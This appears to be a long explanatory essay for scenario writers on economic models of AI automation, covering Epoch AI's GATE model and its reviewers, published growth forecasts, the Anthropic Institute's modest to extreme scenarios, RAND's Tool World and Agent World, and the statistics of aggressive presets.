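The limit is severe at first, becomes very loose near full automation, and depends heavily on $\rho$. Across the range that Epoch AI considers plausible, from −5 to −0.2, the 2.5 in the table could range from 1.5 to 8.5. The default value of $\rho$ comes from a meta-analysis of how easily capital and labour replace each other in the American economy. That is a related question, but the meta-analysis doesn't measure how much a shortage of one kind of work would limit output in an economy with an unlimited supply of another.

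### A planner who knows the future

Besides setting consumption, GATE's planner divides each year's investment among ordinary capital, chips, chip research and algorithm research, and divides compute between training and running AI. The goal is to make this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_t e^{-(\beta - g_L)t}\;\frac{c_t^{\,1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta}$$

$c_t$ is consumption per person in year $t$, and $g_L$ is population growth. $\beta$ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, 5 percent a year by default. $\eta$, set at 1.45, determines how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

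No simple formula gives the best plan, so a computer has to search for one. The search covers five free choices a year for 160 years, or 800 numbers. The program starts with a guess, then repeatedly finds and makes small changes that increase the sum, until further changes barely help. It then reports the first 80 years.

The search solves for the decisions in 2025 and 2045 together, using all the equations and parameters, so the planner knows from the start that AI will eventually automate every task. In Davidson's model, by contrast, investors recognize AI's potential only when it can do 6 percent of tasks.

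A hypothetical example shows why spending jumps immediately. The planner can bring full automation forward from 2041 to 2040 by spending an extra $10 trillion in 2025. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put total pay for labour worldwide at about $50 trillion a year. If a year of full automation is worth that much, its value in 2025, discounted at 5 percent a year, is about $24 trillion, so the planner spends the money. GATE would discount the gain further because people in 2040 would be richer. No real investor could be so sure of the date or expect to collect the whole gain.

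In *GATE*'s default run, about a fifth of world output goes into AI immediately, which the release post calls unrealistic. A writer who starts a story in the run's first year would have to explain a reorganisation of the world economy that didn't happen.

### Three optional brakes

Users can switch on three additions that make the planner more cautious or the economy less flexible. Potlogea and Ho, who worked on GATE, say that the team added them because the default predictions were far too aggressive. The team left the additions off by default to avoid forcing a particular result.

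Competitors can copy a good algorithm, so companies spend less on research than would be best for everyone. One addition to GATE, the "R&D wedge", represents this by dividing research spending by a fixed number when the planner estimates the results. The technical paper sets the wedge at 8, but because $\lambda$ is so small, this makes research look only about 25 percent less productive. That may be part of the reason Potlogea and Ho found that a wedge of 10 barely changed investment in the first year.

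Another makes investors unsure how far automation can go. In Epoch AI's example, they see a 50 percent chance that AI will never do more than half of all tasks, a 30 percent chance that it will stop at 80 percent, and a 20 percent chance that it will do everything. Once AI passes the halfway mark, they drop the first possibility. The rule in the technical paper raises the other two to 60 and 40 percent, as probability theory requires. The documentation instead splits the lost 50 points equally, which gives 55 and 45 percent.

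In either version, the most optimistic possibility always turns out to be true, so investors can be too cautious about the limits of automation but never too hopeful. A GATE run therefore can't include a crash caused by AI falling short of expectations, and a writer who wants one in a scenario has to add it.

The last addition ties every worker to one task, so the middle column of the effective labour table applies instead of the right-hand one. This halves the benefit of unlimited AI when half of all tasks are automated, and cuts it to a tenth when 90 percent are.

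### What Epoch AI left out

GATE holds other productivity constant, so AI systems can do more work in a laboratory but can't discover a better battery or a new drug that makes the rest of the economy more productive. Epoch AI acknowledges in the technical paper that this could make its growth estimates too low. It left such discoveries out partly because they could make growth accelerate without limit, and a planner can't maximise an infinite sum. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) presents a later model, DICE-AI, in which AI both automates tasks and speeds up innovation in general. In that model, the best rate of investment in AI falls and then rises, because ideas get harder to find while the benefits of automation build up slowly.

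GATE also has no competing firms, so nobody can release a system early to beat a rival or hold one back. It doesn't calculate prices, wages or interest rates. Interest rates could have provided a check on the model because they depend on what investors expect, so people could have compared the model's rates with those in real markets years before most of the predicted automation happened. Without wages, a writer can't use the model to look up, for example, what a nurse earns in 2032.

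GATE also leaves out robots. It assumes that software can take over any task once there is enough compute, including manual tasks, so a run could automate bricklaying without anyone building a machine to lay bricks. The model has no separate limit on electricity. It also ignores the supply of training data, an omission that would tend to make automation come too early.

GATE counts all progress in algorithms as more effective compute, though some advances reduce the compute needed for existing abilities and others make new abilities possible. It may therefore put important thresholds too early or too late. Epoch AI did not model the two kinds of advance separately because it thought researchers understood their relationship too poorly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes this distinction in a model of automated AI research.

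According to its documentation, GATE probably predicts poorly near full automation and afterwards. Once AI can do every task that people do, the model's planner has no reason to train better systems, so training drops to zero. Real developers might still want systems that can do things no person can. The planner's foresight also distorts the first years, so the middle of a run is the most useful part.

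The plan GATE computes may not be the best one, so GATE compares it with a much simpler plan and warns of trouble if the simple plan does better. In its original guide to the online version, Epoch AI also advised users to change surprising settings slightly and see whether the result changed a lot. The model moves in steps of a year, so a writer can't use it to determine whether something happens in March or October.

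GATE also omits AI catastrophes, and it includes government action only if the user imposes a measure such as a cap on training runs. These omissions limit the kinds of scenario a run can support.

### Two reviewers

Epoch AI asked outsiders to review the model and published two of their reports. In one, the economist Ben Golub called GATE "an impressive achievement" and recommended publication in an economics journal. He particularly liked the distinction between better algorithms, which improve all existing chips, and better hardware, which improves only new ones. He also thought GATE gave more weight to bottlenecks than many technology leaders do.

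His one real disagreement, which is mostly about wording, was with the idea that an economy accumulates digital workers. He argued that an AI worker is a program people can start and stop, and that the economy accumulates the chips and the ideas behind the program. The technical paper defends the term as a simplification that emphasises how AI could eventually replace every kind of human labour.

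Golub's doubts about $\rho$ matter more. A constant value assumes that people and AI systems depend on each other in the same way throughout the transition. But an AI system that starts out doing routine work for an experienced employee might later supervise or replace that employee. Golub thought many of GATE's broad predictions might not hold if $\rho$ changed over time. The paper acknowledges that a single constant is too simple and cites the same research on this point as he does.

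He also questioned whether companies do too little AI research. Companies ignore the benefits their research brings to others, but they also ignore the risks it creates for others, such as losing control of weapons. Slowing down might therefore be good for society, although it is counted only as a loss in the R&D wedge. Potlogea and Ho later accepted that these harms count against their case for more investment.

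The other reviewer, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, was much more critical. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he wrote that GATE seems to make "fatal assumptions" about the most important questions in takeoff, and that these amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. He asked, for example, whether AI could greatly speed up the construction of chip factories. He also noted that GATE allocates no compute to research experiments, although he believed developers were using more for these than for training or useful work. GATE's fastest preset was much slower than his median forecast, and he couldn't find settings that fixed this.

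Greenblatt spent about three hours on the review, skipped parts of the paper, and said he wasn't always sure what the model included, but his main objection still looks right. In GATE, more compute provides more digital workers, but none of them is a better researcher than a person. Research progress depends on money, and with $\lambda$ at 0.14, even a hundred times as much money doesn't quite double its speed.

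Potlogea and Ho partly accept this criticism. They write that GATE can produce a sudden leap in algorithms only if the whole economy grows at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000 percent a year. They also say that economists criticise GATE for being too fast, while AI researchers criticise it for being too slow. They see this as a reason for moderate confidence in rapid growth.

But opposite errors don't necessarily cancel out. AI research could accelerate sharply while offices and factories barely change, and GATE would then be wrong about both. *AI 2027* describes something close to that combination, and no plausible GATE run could produce numbers for it.

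### After the first release

In the technical paper Epoch AI promised regular updates, and in the release post it promised a more detailed study of the results. It does not appear to have released a second version of GATE. In its report on the previous year's work, Epoch AI (2026) called GATE the most complete macroeconomic model of AI automation it knew of, but said it still had to be calibrated with real-world data. For 2026 it planned a different interactive model, which would extend current trends in revenue and compute over the next few years. In late November 2026, GATE's documentation still listed starting values of 2025 for the year and $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for the largest training run, so anyone who wants a simulation that begins in the present has to update them first.

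## 2025–2026: describing a world of explosive economic growth

In GATE's default run, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. In June 2025, Potlogea and Ho called this outcome "extremely unlikely". In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance at about one in a thousand. Benzell said the easiest way to get such growth would be a rebound in 2027 after much of the economy was destroyed in 2026.

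No such acceleration is under way. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Bank of America estimated AI's effect on the economy so far at 0.1 percent, compared with global growth of 3.5 percent. A writer can still move the run to a later decade, but then has to describe an economy unlike any in history.

### How 30 percent of tasks can produce 20 percent growth

In the default run, growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. It passes 30 percent a year when AI can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. This surprised Potlogea and Ho, who had expected the tasks left to people to limit output more.

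GATE's bottleneck formula helps to explain the result. If workers can change tasks and nobody builds extra machines, unlimited AI labour on 10 percent of tasks raises output by 19 percent, and on 30 percent of tasks by 80 percent. Going from 10 to 30 percent therefore multiplies output by about 1.5. If that takes two years, the economy grows by 23 percent a year (the match with the 2027 figure is a coincidence). If it takes ten years, growth is only about 4 percent a year. Bottlenecks limit the size of the economy at each level of automation, but its growth rate also depends on how quickly automation spreads.

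Automation happens quickly in the model because its planner invests so much. The optimal plan invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest actual commitments at the time, was for $500 billion.

Potlogea and Ho also ran GATE with all three optional features that slow growth turned on, and with investors who believed there was a 50 percent chance that AI would never do more than 30 percent of tasks. Growth still reached 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks and became explosive near full automation.

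They rejected the 2027 figure but still took these results as a reason to expect faster growth than they had before. They had started from a standard economic model, added the obstacles sceptics usually mention, and found that these mattered less than expected. They concluded that nobody should put the chance of 30 percent growth this century below 1 percent or above 99 percent.

That conclusion is modest enough to accept, but the runs support it less than they appear to, because they all share the same basic structure, which leaves out robots and the slow spread of technology through firms. The model also greatly overestimates AI investment, which people can already check. Adding both research brakes and doubtful investors lowers the first year's AI spending only to about 15 percent of world output, still far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho suggest several explanations, including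 fear of future taxes and regulation, but say they can't identify the main one.

### Living with a doubling every three years

The time an economy takes to double at a growth rate $g$ is

$$\text{years to double} = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 14 | 2.1 |
| 12% | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| 23% | 3.3 | 22 |
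| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |
| 100% | 1 | 33,000 |

If the economy grows 12 percent a year, a writer can borrow details from history, since some East Asian economies grew about that fast at their peak in the 20th century. At 23 percent a year, a hospital that takes eight years to plan and build opens in an economy five times as large as when planning began. At the same rate, a family that spends 30 percent of its income on a fixed mortgage payment spends less than 4 percent ten years later, if its income keeps up with output. Banks would presumably expect this and charge much more interest.

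Many other details of daily life depend on things that GATE doesn't calculate.

| Subject | What GATE provides | What the writer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | One all-purpose product, divided between consumption and investment | What people actually make |
| Buyers | One typical household and a planner | Customers, and people who can't pay |
| Wages | Nothing | Pay, and other sources of income |
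| Land | Nothing, unless the user adds fixed inputs | Rents, owners, planning rules |
| Energy | A limit on heat from chips | Power stations and fuel prices |
| Construction | Total spending on buildings and machines | Sites, crews, permits, delays |

Wages are the hardest gap to fill because they could rise or fall. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of growth theory, finds that full automation would shrink workers' share of output while output rose enormously. If output rises tenfold and the workers' share falls from 60 to 12 percent, total wages double. If the share falls to 3 percent, they halve. A writer can therefore use the same growth rate in a story about well-paid workers or ruined ones, as long as the workers' share of output is consistent with their pay.

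### Forecasts from 0.07 to 30 points

Published forecasts vary too much to settle which growth rate a story should use. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points.

The lowest estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who assumed that AI could affect 20 percent of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. AI would save 27 percent of the labour cost of each automated task, and labour accounts for a little over half of all costs, so productivity would rise by about 0.7 percent in a decade. Harford (2025) observes in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that people might not notice a gain of this size.

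Goldman Sachs estimated that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth for a decade after most businesses adopt it. The estimate excludes outdoor and physical jobs. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulated growth of about 18 percent a year, assuming that AI automates everything within 20 years. Wages fall by about 85 percent in the same simulation.

Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that Cunningham divides the forecasters into AI insiders and "economists and institutionalists". But much of the difference between Acemoglu's figure and Korinek and Suh's comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do, which is an engineering question. Acemoglu's calculation doesn't cover full automation, so it doesn't show that full automation would produce little growth.

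The 30-point estimate comes from GATE and is a conditional forecast. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, as saying he does not personally expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

### Robots by 2038

In a conversation recorded in 2025, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI extended current trends to 2040, choosing the outcome that seemed most likely at each stage. Their projected path is much slower than GATE's.

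| Year | State of AI | Economic growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Training runs are a thousand times larger than in 2025, and AI companies earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year | About 4% in the US |
| 2035 | AI can do every cognitive task as cheaply as people | About 10% |
| 2038 | Robot workers number in the hundreds of millions or more | No figure |
| 2040 | "My forecasting fails" | No figure |

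Edelman disagreed with GATE mainly about investment. Under Edelman's rule of thumb, investors spend about ten times AI's current yearly revenue rather than planning decades ahead. The first tenfold expansion of infrastructure takes one year, the second two and the third three, so a thousandfold expansion takes six years.

Growth then stays near 10 percent until robots arrive. Epoch AI estimates that tasks people could do remotely take up only about 30 percent of American working time. Automating them over a decade might produce 10 percent annual growth, but the speakers doubted that it could produce 30 percent.

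They put the price of a humanoid robot that is still worse than a human worker at between $100,000 and $1 million. At 5 percent interest, the interest alone is $50,000 a year on a million-dollar robot and $5,000 on a $100,000 one. Somewhere between those prices, a factory owner would start to consider replacing workers with robots.

$100 billion buys a million robots at $100,000 each. If those are profitable, investors might spend $1 trillion and then $10 trillion, bringing the total to about 100 million robots within roughly three years. The speakers compared this with car production but put world output at 100,000 cars a year. The true figure is tens of millions, so mass production on this scale has a precedent, though the car industry took decades to reach it.

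AI could change manual work before robots become cheap. One speaker imagined an untrained worker pointing a phone at a machine while AI shows where to put each hand. Many more people could then do skilled jobs, so the pay for those jobs would fall. The other speaker expected a smaller effect on production, because the new workers would still have to share the existing machines.

Neither speaker thought the whole path was likely. One put the median date for a world like this perhaps a decade later.

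### A dividend paid in computing power

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes much faster growth in a scenario where a treaty between the US and China delays superintelligence until 2040. The project recommends the treaty but does not expect it to happen. It presents the treaty's later effects as predictions, so its growth figures are forecasts conditional on the treaty.

The scenario comes with two supplements on growth, *Economics of Plan A* and *Economic Growth Explorer*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the scenario, reports that growth reaches double and even triple digits. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the economy roughly doubling every year, with only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

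*AI 2040* answers some of the questions that GATE leaves open. In its scenario, people without jobs can buy things because the government pays every citizen a dividend tied to the supply of computing power. The fastest growth happens in special economic zones, where all the treaty's members can watch what the new factories make. They have reason to watch, because if two economies start at the same size and grow by 150 and 100 percent a year, the first will be about nine times as large as the second after ten years.

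The dividend starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. That is a 64-fold rise in two years, while an economy that doubled every year would grow fourfold. Paying $1.6 million to each of about 340 million Americans would take $540 trillion, some 18 times US output in 2025.

The dollar figures are adjusted for extreme deflation, and the dividend follows computing power, which can grow much faster than everything else. A character with $1.6 million a year could presumably run many AI assistants, but might not be able to afford 64 times as much seafront as in 2033, because the supply of seafront hasn't grown.

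### The case for 4 or 5 percent

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) agree that AI's abilities are exploding. But they consider growth above 10 percent in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline. They add that the uncertainty is enormous and that they aren't making a forecast. Even the model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which comes from Anthropic's institute, reaches double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario.

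Moll and Imas suggest deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich requires growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as they were at the start. If growth starts slowly, at 2 percent a year for the first five years, it must then average about 6 percent a year for people to be twice as rich by year 15.

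They don't claim that economic theory rules out explosive growth. An ordinary textbook model produces it once machines can replace workers. Their objection is that such models need five assumptions to hold together:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People continue to spend heavily on the things AI has automated.
- Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest in producing it.
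- Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so technology also improves explosively.

The assumption about spending matters because real GDP growth is roughly the average growth of everything the economy produces, weighted by how much people spend on each thing. If output grows by 50 percent a year in automated industries and by 2 percent elsewhere, and people spend half their money on each, the economy grows by 26 percent. But automated goods get cheaper, and people may spend what they save on rent, restaurants and nurses. If automated goods fall to a tenth of spending, growth drops to about 7 percent, even though automated output still grows by 50 percent a year.

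Moll and Imas list several things that could keep spending on the slower part of the economy: messy jobs that AI can't fully take over, services in which the human relationship is part of the product, and scarce physical inputs. Benzell and Fradkin similarly note that housing needs political permission and new treatments need clinical trials. They also point out that for the whole world economy to grow by 23 percent, gains of that size would have to reach the average worker, and many people still mine ore by hand.

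Demand could also fall short if automation cuts wage income faster than its owners spend their profits, and firms may then see no reason to build more. *AI could cause a drop in GDP even if markets are competitive* presents a simple model in which more automation could lower output for a time.

Moll and Imas point to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that the explosion in abilities has already begun. But a mathematical proof does not speed up physical work such as building houses.

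Moll and Imas have bet that American output per person won't grow by 15 percent in any year through 2033. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the bet measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound after a slump wouldn't count. The commentator Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against such growth. The bet only loosely tests their argument, because they could win even if growth reached 12 percent.

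### Factories that build factories

The best reply to Moll and Imas is that explosive growth doesn't need all five assumptions. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* imagines investors who pay for factories staffed entirely by robots, which make more robots and more factories. This part of the economy reinvests everything it produces:

$$\text{yearly change in } K = g\,K + s\,Y$$

$K$ is the value of the robot factories and $g$ is the rate at which they can reproduce. The ordinary economy produces output $Y$ and invests a share $s$ of it in the factories each year.

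If $Y$ is $100 trillion, $s$ is 0.1 percent, and the factories double every year, they are worth about $102 trillion after ten years. If investors put in ten times as much, the factories pass $100 trillion in just under seven years. The extra money brings the date forward but doesn't change the long-run growth rate, which depends only on how quickly the factories can copy themselves.

The robot sector can grow without consumers because it uses its own products. It can also grow without households spending their money on automated goods and without explosive progress in research. According to *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

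The remaining assumption is that automation in the physical world will be fast. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote work already includes real-time control and spatial reasoning. If so, such a system would lack only the robot hardware needed for physical work.

Economists often respond to predictions of explosive growth by arguing that a few slow tasks can hold back everything else, and they base their estimates on past automation. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks this is unlikely to persuade the optimists because the models contain nothing specific to AI. Someone who expects machines to do every task, including the slow ones, has little reason to accept a limit estimated from earlier machines that could do only some tasks.

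But the reply works only if the factories reproduce quickly. With the same $100 billion a year and a doubling time of five years, they are worth about $2 trillion after ten years, which is a large industry but not explosive growth. The factories also need ore, land and electricity from outside, the kind of scarce inputs that Moll and Imas mention. For a deadline in the late 2030s, and with humanoid robots still expensive and worse than people, Moll and Imas have the stronger argument. Their argument is much weaker for 2080, a date they explicitly decline to argue about.

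A novelist also has to explain what the factories are for. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* doubts that consumers could afford the products, and suggests that arms races or ever larger statues of a leader could absorb unlimited output. Either idea could support a novel, but the novels would be very different.

### What GDP would miss

Moll and Imas warn that GDP may not fully capture what people gain from AI. GDP can also rise without anyone gaining much. National accounts count new factories as investment, so a robot sector could push growth above 30 percent while households consume no more than before.

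Both problems already exist in a mild form. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution by counting enormous spending on equipment, but can also understate its wider benefits, partly because companies often record the cost of training a model as a running expense instead of an investment. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that American datacentre investment has risen sharply, with only small effects on productivity growth so far.

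The changes readers would care about most can be nearly invisible in these figures. Suppose AI helps invent a $1,000 pill that replaces ten years of treatment at $50,000 a year. This may be the most important event of the decade for the patient, but spending on the disease falls by more than 99 percent. Measured output falls with it, unless statisticians treat the pill as a far cheaper version of the old treatment.

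Free extras are also hard to count in GDP. Fradkin's podcast uses AI to produce transcripts that it probably wouldn't have otherwise. Listeners get something useful, but the podcast saves no wages and has no new product to sell. Benzell thought that economists a century from now, with better ways to value such improvements, might find that welfare grew much faster than GDP at the start of takeoff.

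## 2023–2026: modest, central and extreme settings as families of scenarios

A preset is a complete set of parameter values saved under a name, such as "best guess" or "aggressive". It becomes a scenario when other people use the name in place of the numbers. They can then discuss "the extreme scenario" without knowing that it also fixes, for example, how quickly employers advertise new jobs. Presets often come in families of three or four that share the same equations and range from slow to fast.

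The Full Takeoff Model's website has a best-guess preset that sets every parameter to Davidson's preferred value. Kokotajlo suggested loading it and lowering the training requirement from $10^{36}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP to make a companion to *What 2026 looks like*.

The website also has a page that compares several scenarios side by side, and two Monte Carlo analyses, one labelled aggressive. In the aggressive analysis, Epoch AI changed only the range for the training requirement. A run with every parameter at its fast end could also be called aggressive, but that would be a far stronger assumption.

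GATE also has presets, and its documentation lists a default value for each of its 35 parameters and a range for most of them. It isn't always clear which end of a range is the aggressive one. For example, Epoch AI considers FLOP gap fractions from about 40 to 80 percent plausible. With the default training requirement and the documentation's verbal definition of the fraction, automation starts to rise at $10^{27.9}$ FLOP if the fraction is 80 percent, and at $10^{32.2}$ FLOP if it is 40 percent. The 80 percent setting brings disruption much sooner, but the 40 percent setting concentrates it in a shorter period, so a writer who picks the "aggressive" value has to know whether that means early or sudden.

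### A scenario that travelled

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh rank human tasks by complexity and assume that machines master ever more complex ones as computing power grows. In their business-as-usual scenario, enough complex tasks always remain for people, and wages keep rising. In the two AGI scenarios, human tasks have a maximum complexity, which machines reach after 20 years in "baseline AGI" and after five in "aggressive AGI". Wages collapse in both.

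The "baseline" scenario, in which machines can do everything within 20 years, has a confusing name. It is the slower of the two AGI scenarios, and the scenario that continues past trends is called "business as usual".

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developing advanced AI in an economy devoted to growth makes it more dangerous. It illustrates the range of possible futures with five lines for world GDP per person up to 2050, which run from "Human extinction" to "Intelligence explosion" and include a "Baseline AGI" line. Each line takes the average yearly growth rate calculated from a study's results and applies it to the whole period.

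Averaging removes any acceleration, and a GDP chart doesn't show wages, so the most dramatic result of Korinek and Suh's scenario is missing. The five lines also come from studies with different assumptions. As O'Neill and colleagues point out, the low estimates are based only on what recent models can do, while the high ones assume AGI. The gap between two lines therefore reflects disagreements about both technology and economics. Presets from a single model avoid this problem.

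### Modest, substantial and extreme

The Anthropic Institute's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (September 2026) is one such family of scenarios and covers the US economy up to the start of 2030. Korinek and colleagues give a source or reason for every value they use.

The pace of AI is exogenous and enters the model through three quantities:

$$\text{rise in productivity} \approx 0.6 \times m \times d \times a$$

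Here $m$ is the share of the economy's work that AI affects, and $d$ is the share of that work people do with AI. $a$ is the natural logarithm of the factor by which productivity rises when they do, so 0.45 means a gain of 57 percent. The 0.6 is labour's share of income before AI. In the substantial scenario, the formula gives $0.6 \times 0.30 \times 0.40 \times 0.45 = 0.032$, or about 3 percent.

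Four more settings determine how hard the change is on workers.

| Setting for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI affects ($m$) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI ($d$) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI does the work alone instead of helping a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
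| Ease of finding work in the other group of occupations (0.17 is normal) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Share of missing staff that growing occupations advertise for each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

Each pace setting is at most three times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but the product of these settings is 20 times as high. The last row is an exception because faster advertising in the extreme scenario helps displaced workers, so the extreme scenario doesn't set everything to its most painful value.

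All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affected 14 percent of work and people used it for about a tenth of that work. The scenarios differ little until after 2027.

| Result for 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
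| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

These results let a scenario writer give two characters in the same town opposite experiences, which GATE can't do. In the extreme scenario, AI can't do an electrician's work, and electricians earn a third more than they would have without AI. An accountant who still has a job earns 11.5 percent less, and many former colleagues are looking for work.

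Workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because labour gets a smaller share of a much larger economy. Owners of capital receive the entire gain. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring the incomes of cognitive workers would cost about 9 percent of GDP, close to what the US spends on Social Security and Medicare together. The model does not include politics, so whether a government would do this is up to the scenario writer.

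This scenario is extreme only relative to the others in its family, and much faster futures are conceivable. AI affects only half of all work, although the model would allow 62 percent, and robots make no rapid progress. AI also barely speeds up innovation, raising the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, partly because research still depends on physical tasks. Korinek and colleagues say that their model can't produce the research-driven explosions found in some other models, so 15.4 percent is not an upper limit.

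### Settings that all three scenarios share

Comparing the three scenarios shows only the effect of the settings that differ between them. Two of the settings they share are highly uncertain and matter a great deal.

One setting is how much new capital investors supply when returns rise. Average wages rise in all three published scenarios, but changing this setting alone can reverse that result. At the standard value, average wages in the extreme scenario end up 9.7 percent higher than without AI. If the supply of capital responds only a third as strongly, they end up 9.2 percent lower.

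The results also depend on how quickly wages in cognitive jobs adjust. In the extreme scenario, half of the gap between actual wages and the level that would restore full employment closes each year, and 17.9 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. If wages adjust at once, only 2.6 percent are unemployed, but cognitive wages are 42 percent lower than they would be without AI. If only a tenth of the gap closes each year, cognitive wages are 2.8 percent higher than without AI, and 24 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. A writer could therefore use the extreme pace of AI for a story about pay cuts or one about layoffs.

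### What Americans expected

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. They didn't ask about GDP or unemployment. They then used the model to simulate an economy from each person's answers.

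The median results closely matched the substantial scenario. GDP was 8.6 percent higher than without AI and growing by 5.3 percent a year, and unemployment was 4.6 percent.

The answers themselves matched less well. The median respondent expected AI to do six of the eight tasks as well as a professional by 2030, which would make it more capable than in the substantial scenario. But they expected AI to work alone only about half the time, as in the modest scenario. These differences partly cancel out. The simulations also used the substantial scenario's values for everything the survey didn't cover, which probably brought the results a little closer together.

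Only 3,259 people answered all five questions, and they disagreed widely. For the middle half of them, the gain in GDP ranged from 3 to 19 percent. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time on a task that suited it, while 49 percent expected it to at least halve the time. The median saving was one third, but only about a fifth of people expected a saving of more than zero but less than half. The substantial scenario is near the middle of public opinion in this survey, but this is weak evidence that it will happen.

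### Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a RAND report, has two scenarios that differ by a rule rather than a list of settings. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, it can also replace workers and researchers, and companies can make as many copies of it as their computing power allows. Sytsma used Monte Carlo simulation for everything else, covering 2025 to 2045, so each world is a range of futures.

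Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. The average is higher because growth in a few runs was enormous. Compounding strengthens this effect. If Tool World grows by 2 percent a year, a lead of 2.6 points makes Agent World's economy about 1.7 times as large after 20 years, and a lead of 3.8 points makes it about 2.1 times as large. But Sytsma's headline ratio for 2045 is about 3.6, presumably because the fastest runs dominate the average. The median is therefore a better basis for a scenario of a typical Agent World.

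Sytsma acknowledges that much of the gap follows from the definitions, because the number of people limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World. Tool World still grew faster in about 2 percent of simulations, in which agents were inefficient and short of computing power. The best predictors of the gap were the rate at which computing power turns into agents and the rate of investment in computing.

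Sytsma also calculated that forgoing Agent World would make economic sense only if doing so brought other benefits, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. But Agent World assumes that developers have already made autonomous AI safe, so the calculation estimates the economic gains lost through caution but not the harm that caution might prevent.

### Five aggressive settings at once

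A single assumption separates Sytsma's worlds. An aggressive preset may combine many assumptions, and the combination can be much less likely than any one of them.

Suppose that a model has five independent parameters that matter equally. The user sets each one at its 90th percentile, so there is a 10 percent chance that the true value is at least that aggressive. The chance that all five true values are is

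$$0.1^5 = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

This makes the preset look a little worse than it is, because other combinations can produce an equally fast takeoff. One parameter might be even more aggressive and the others less so. If the parameters follow normal distributions and their effects add up, the preset's result lies this many standard deviations above the middle:

$$z = \frac{1.28\,n}{\sqrt{n + n(n-1)r}}$$

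Here $n$ is the number of parameters and $r$ is the correlation between each pair. With five independent parameters, $z$ is 2.87, and the chance of a result at least that fast is about 1 in 480. A user who wants a result with a 1 in 10 chance of being exceeded would set each parameter at about its 72nd percentile.

Correlation changes the answer dramatically.

| Correlation between parameters | Chance that all five are at least this aggressive | Chance of a result at least this fast |
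|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 480 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 20 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

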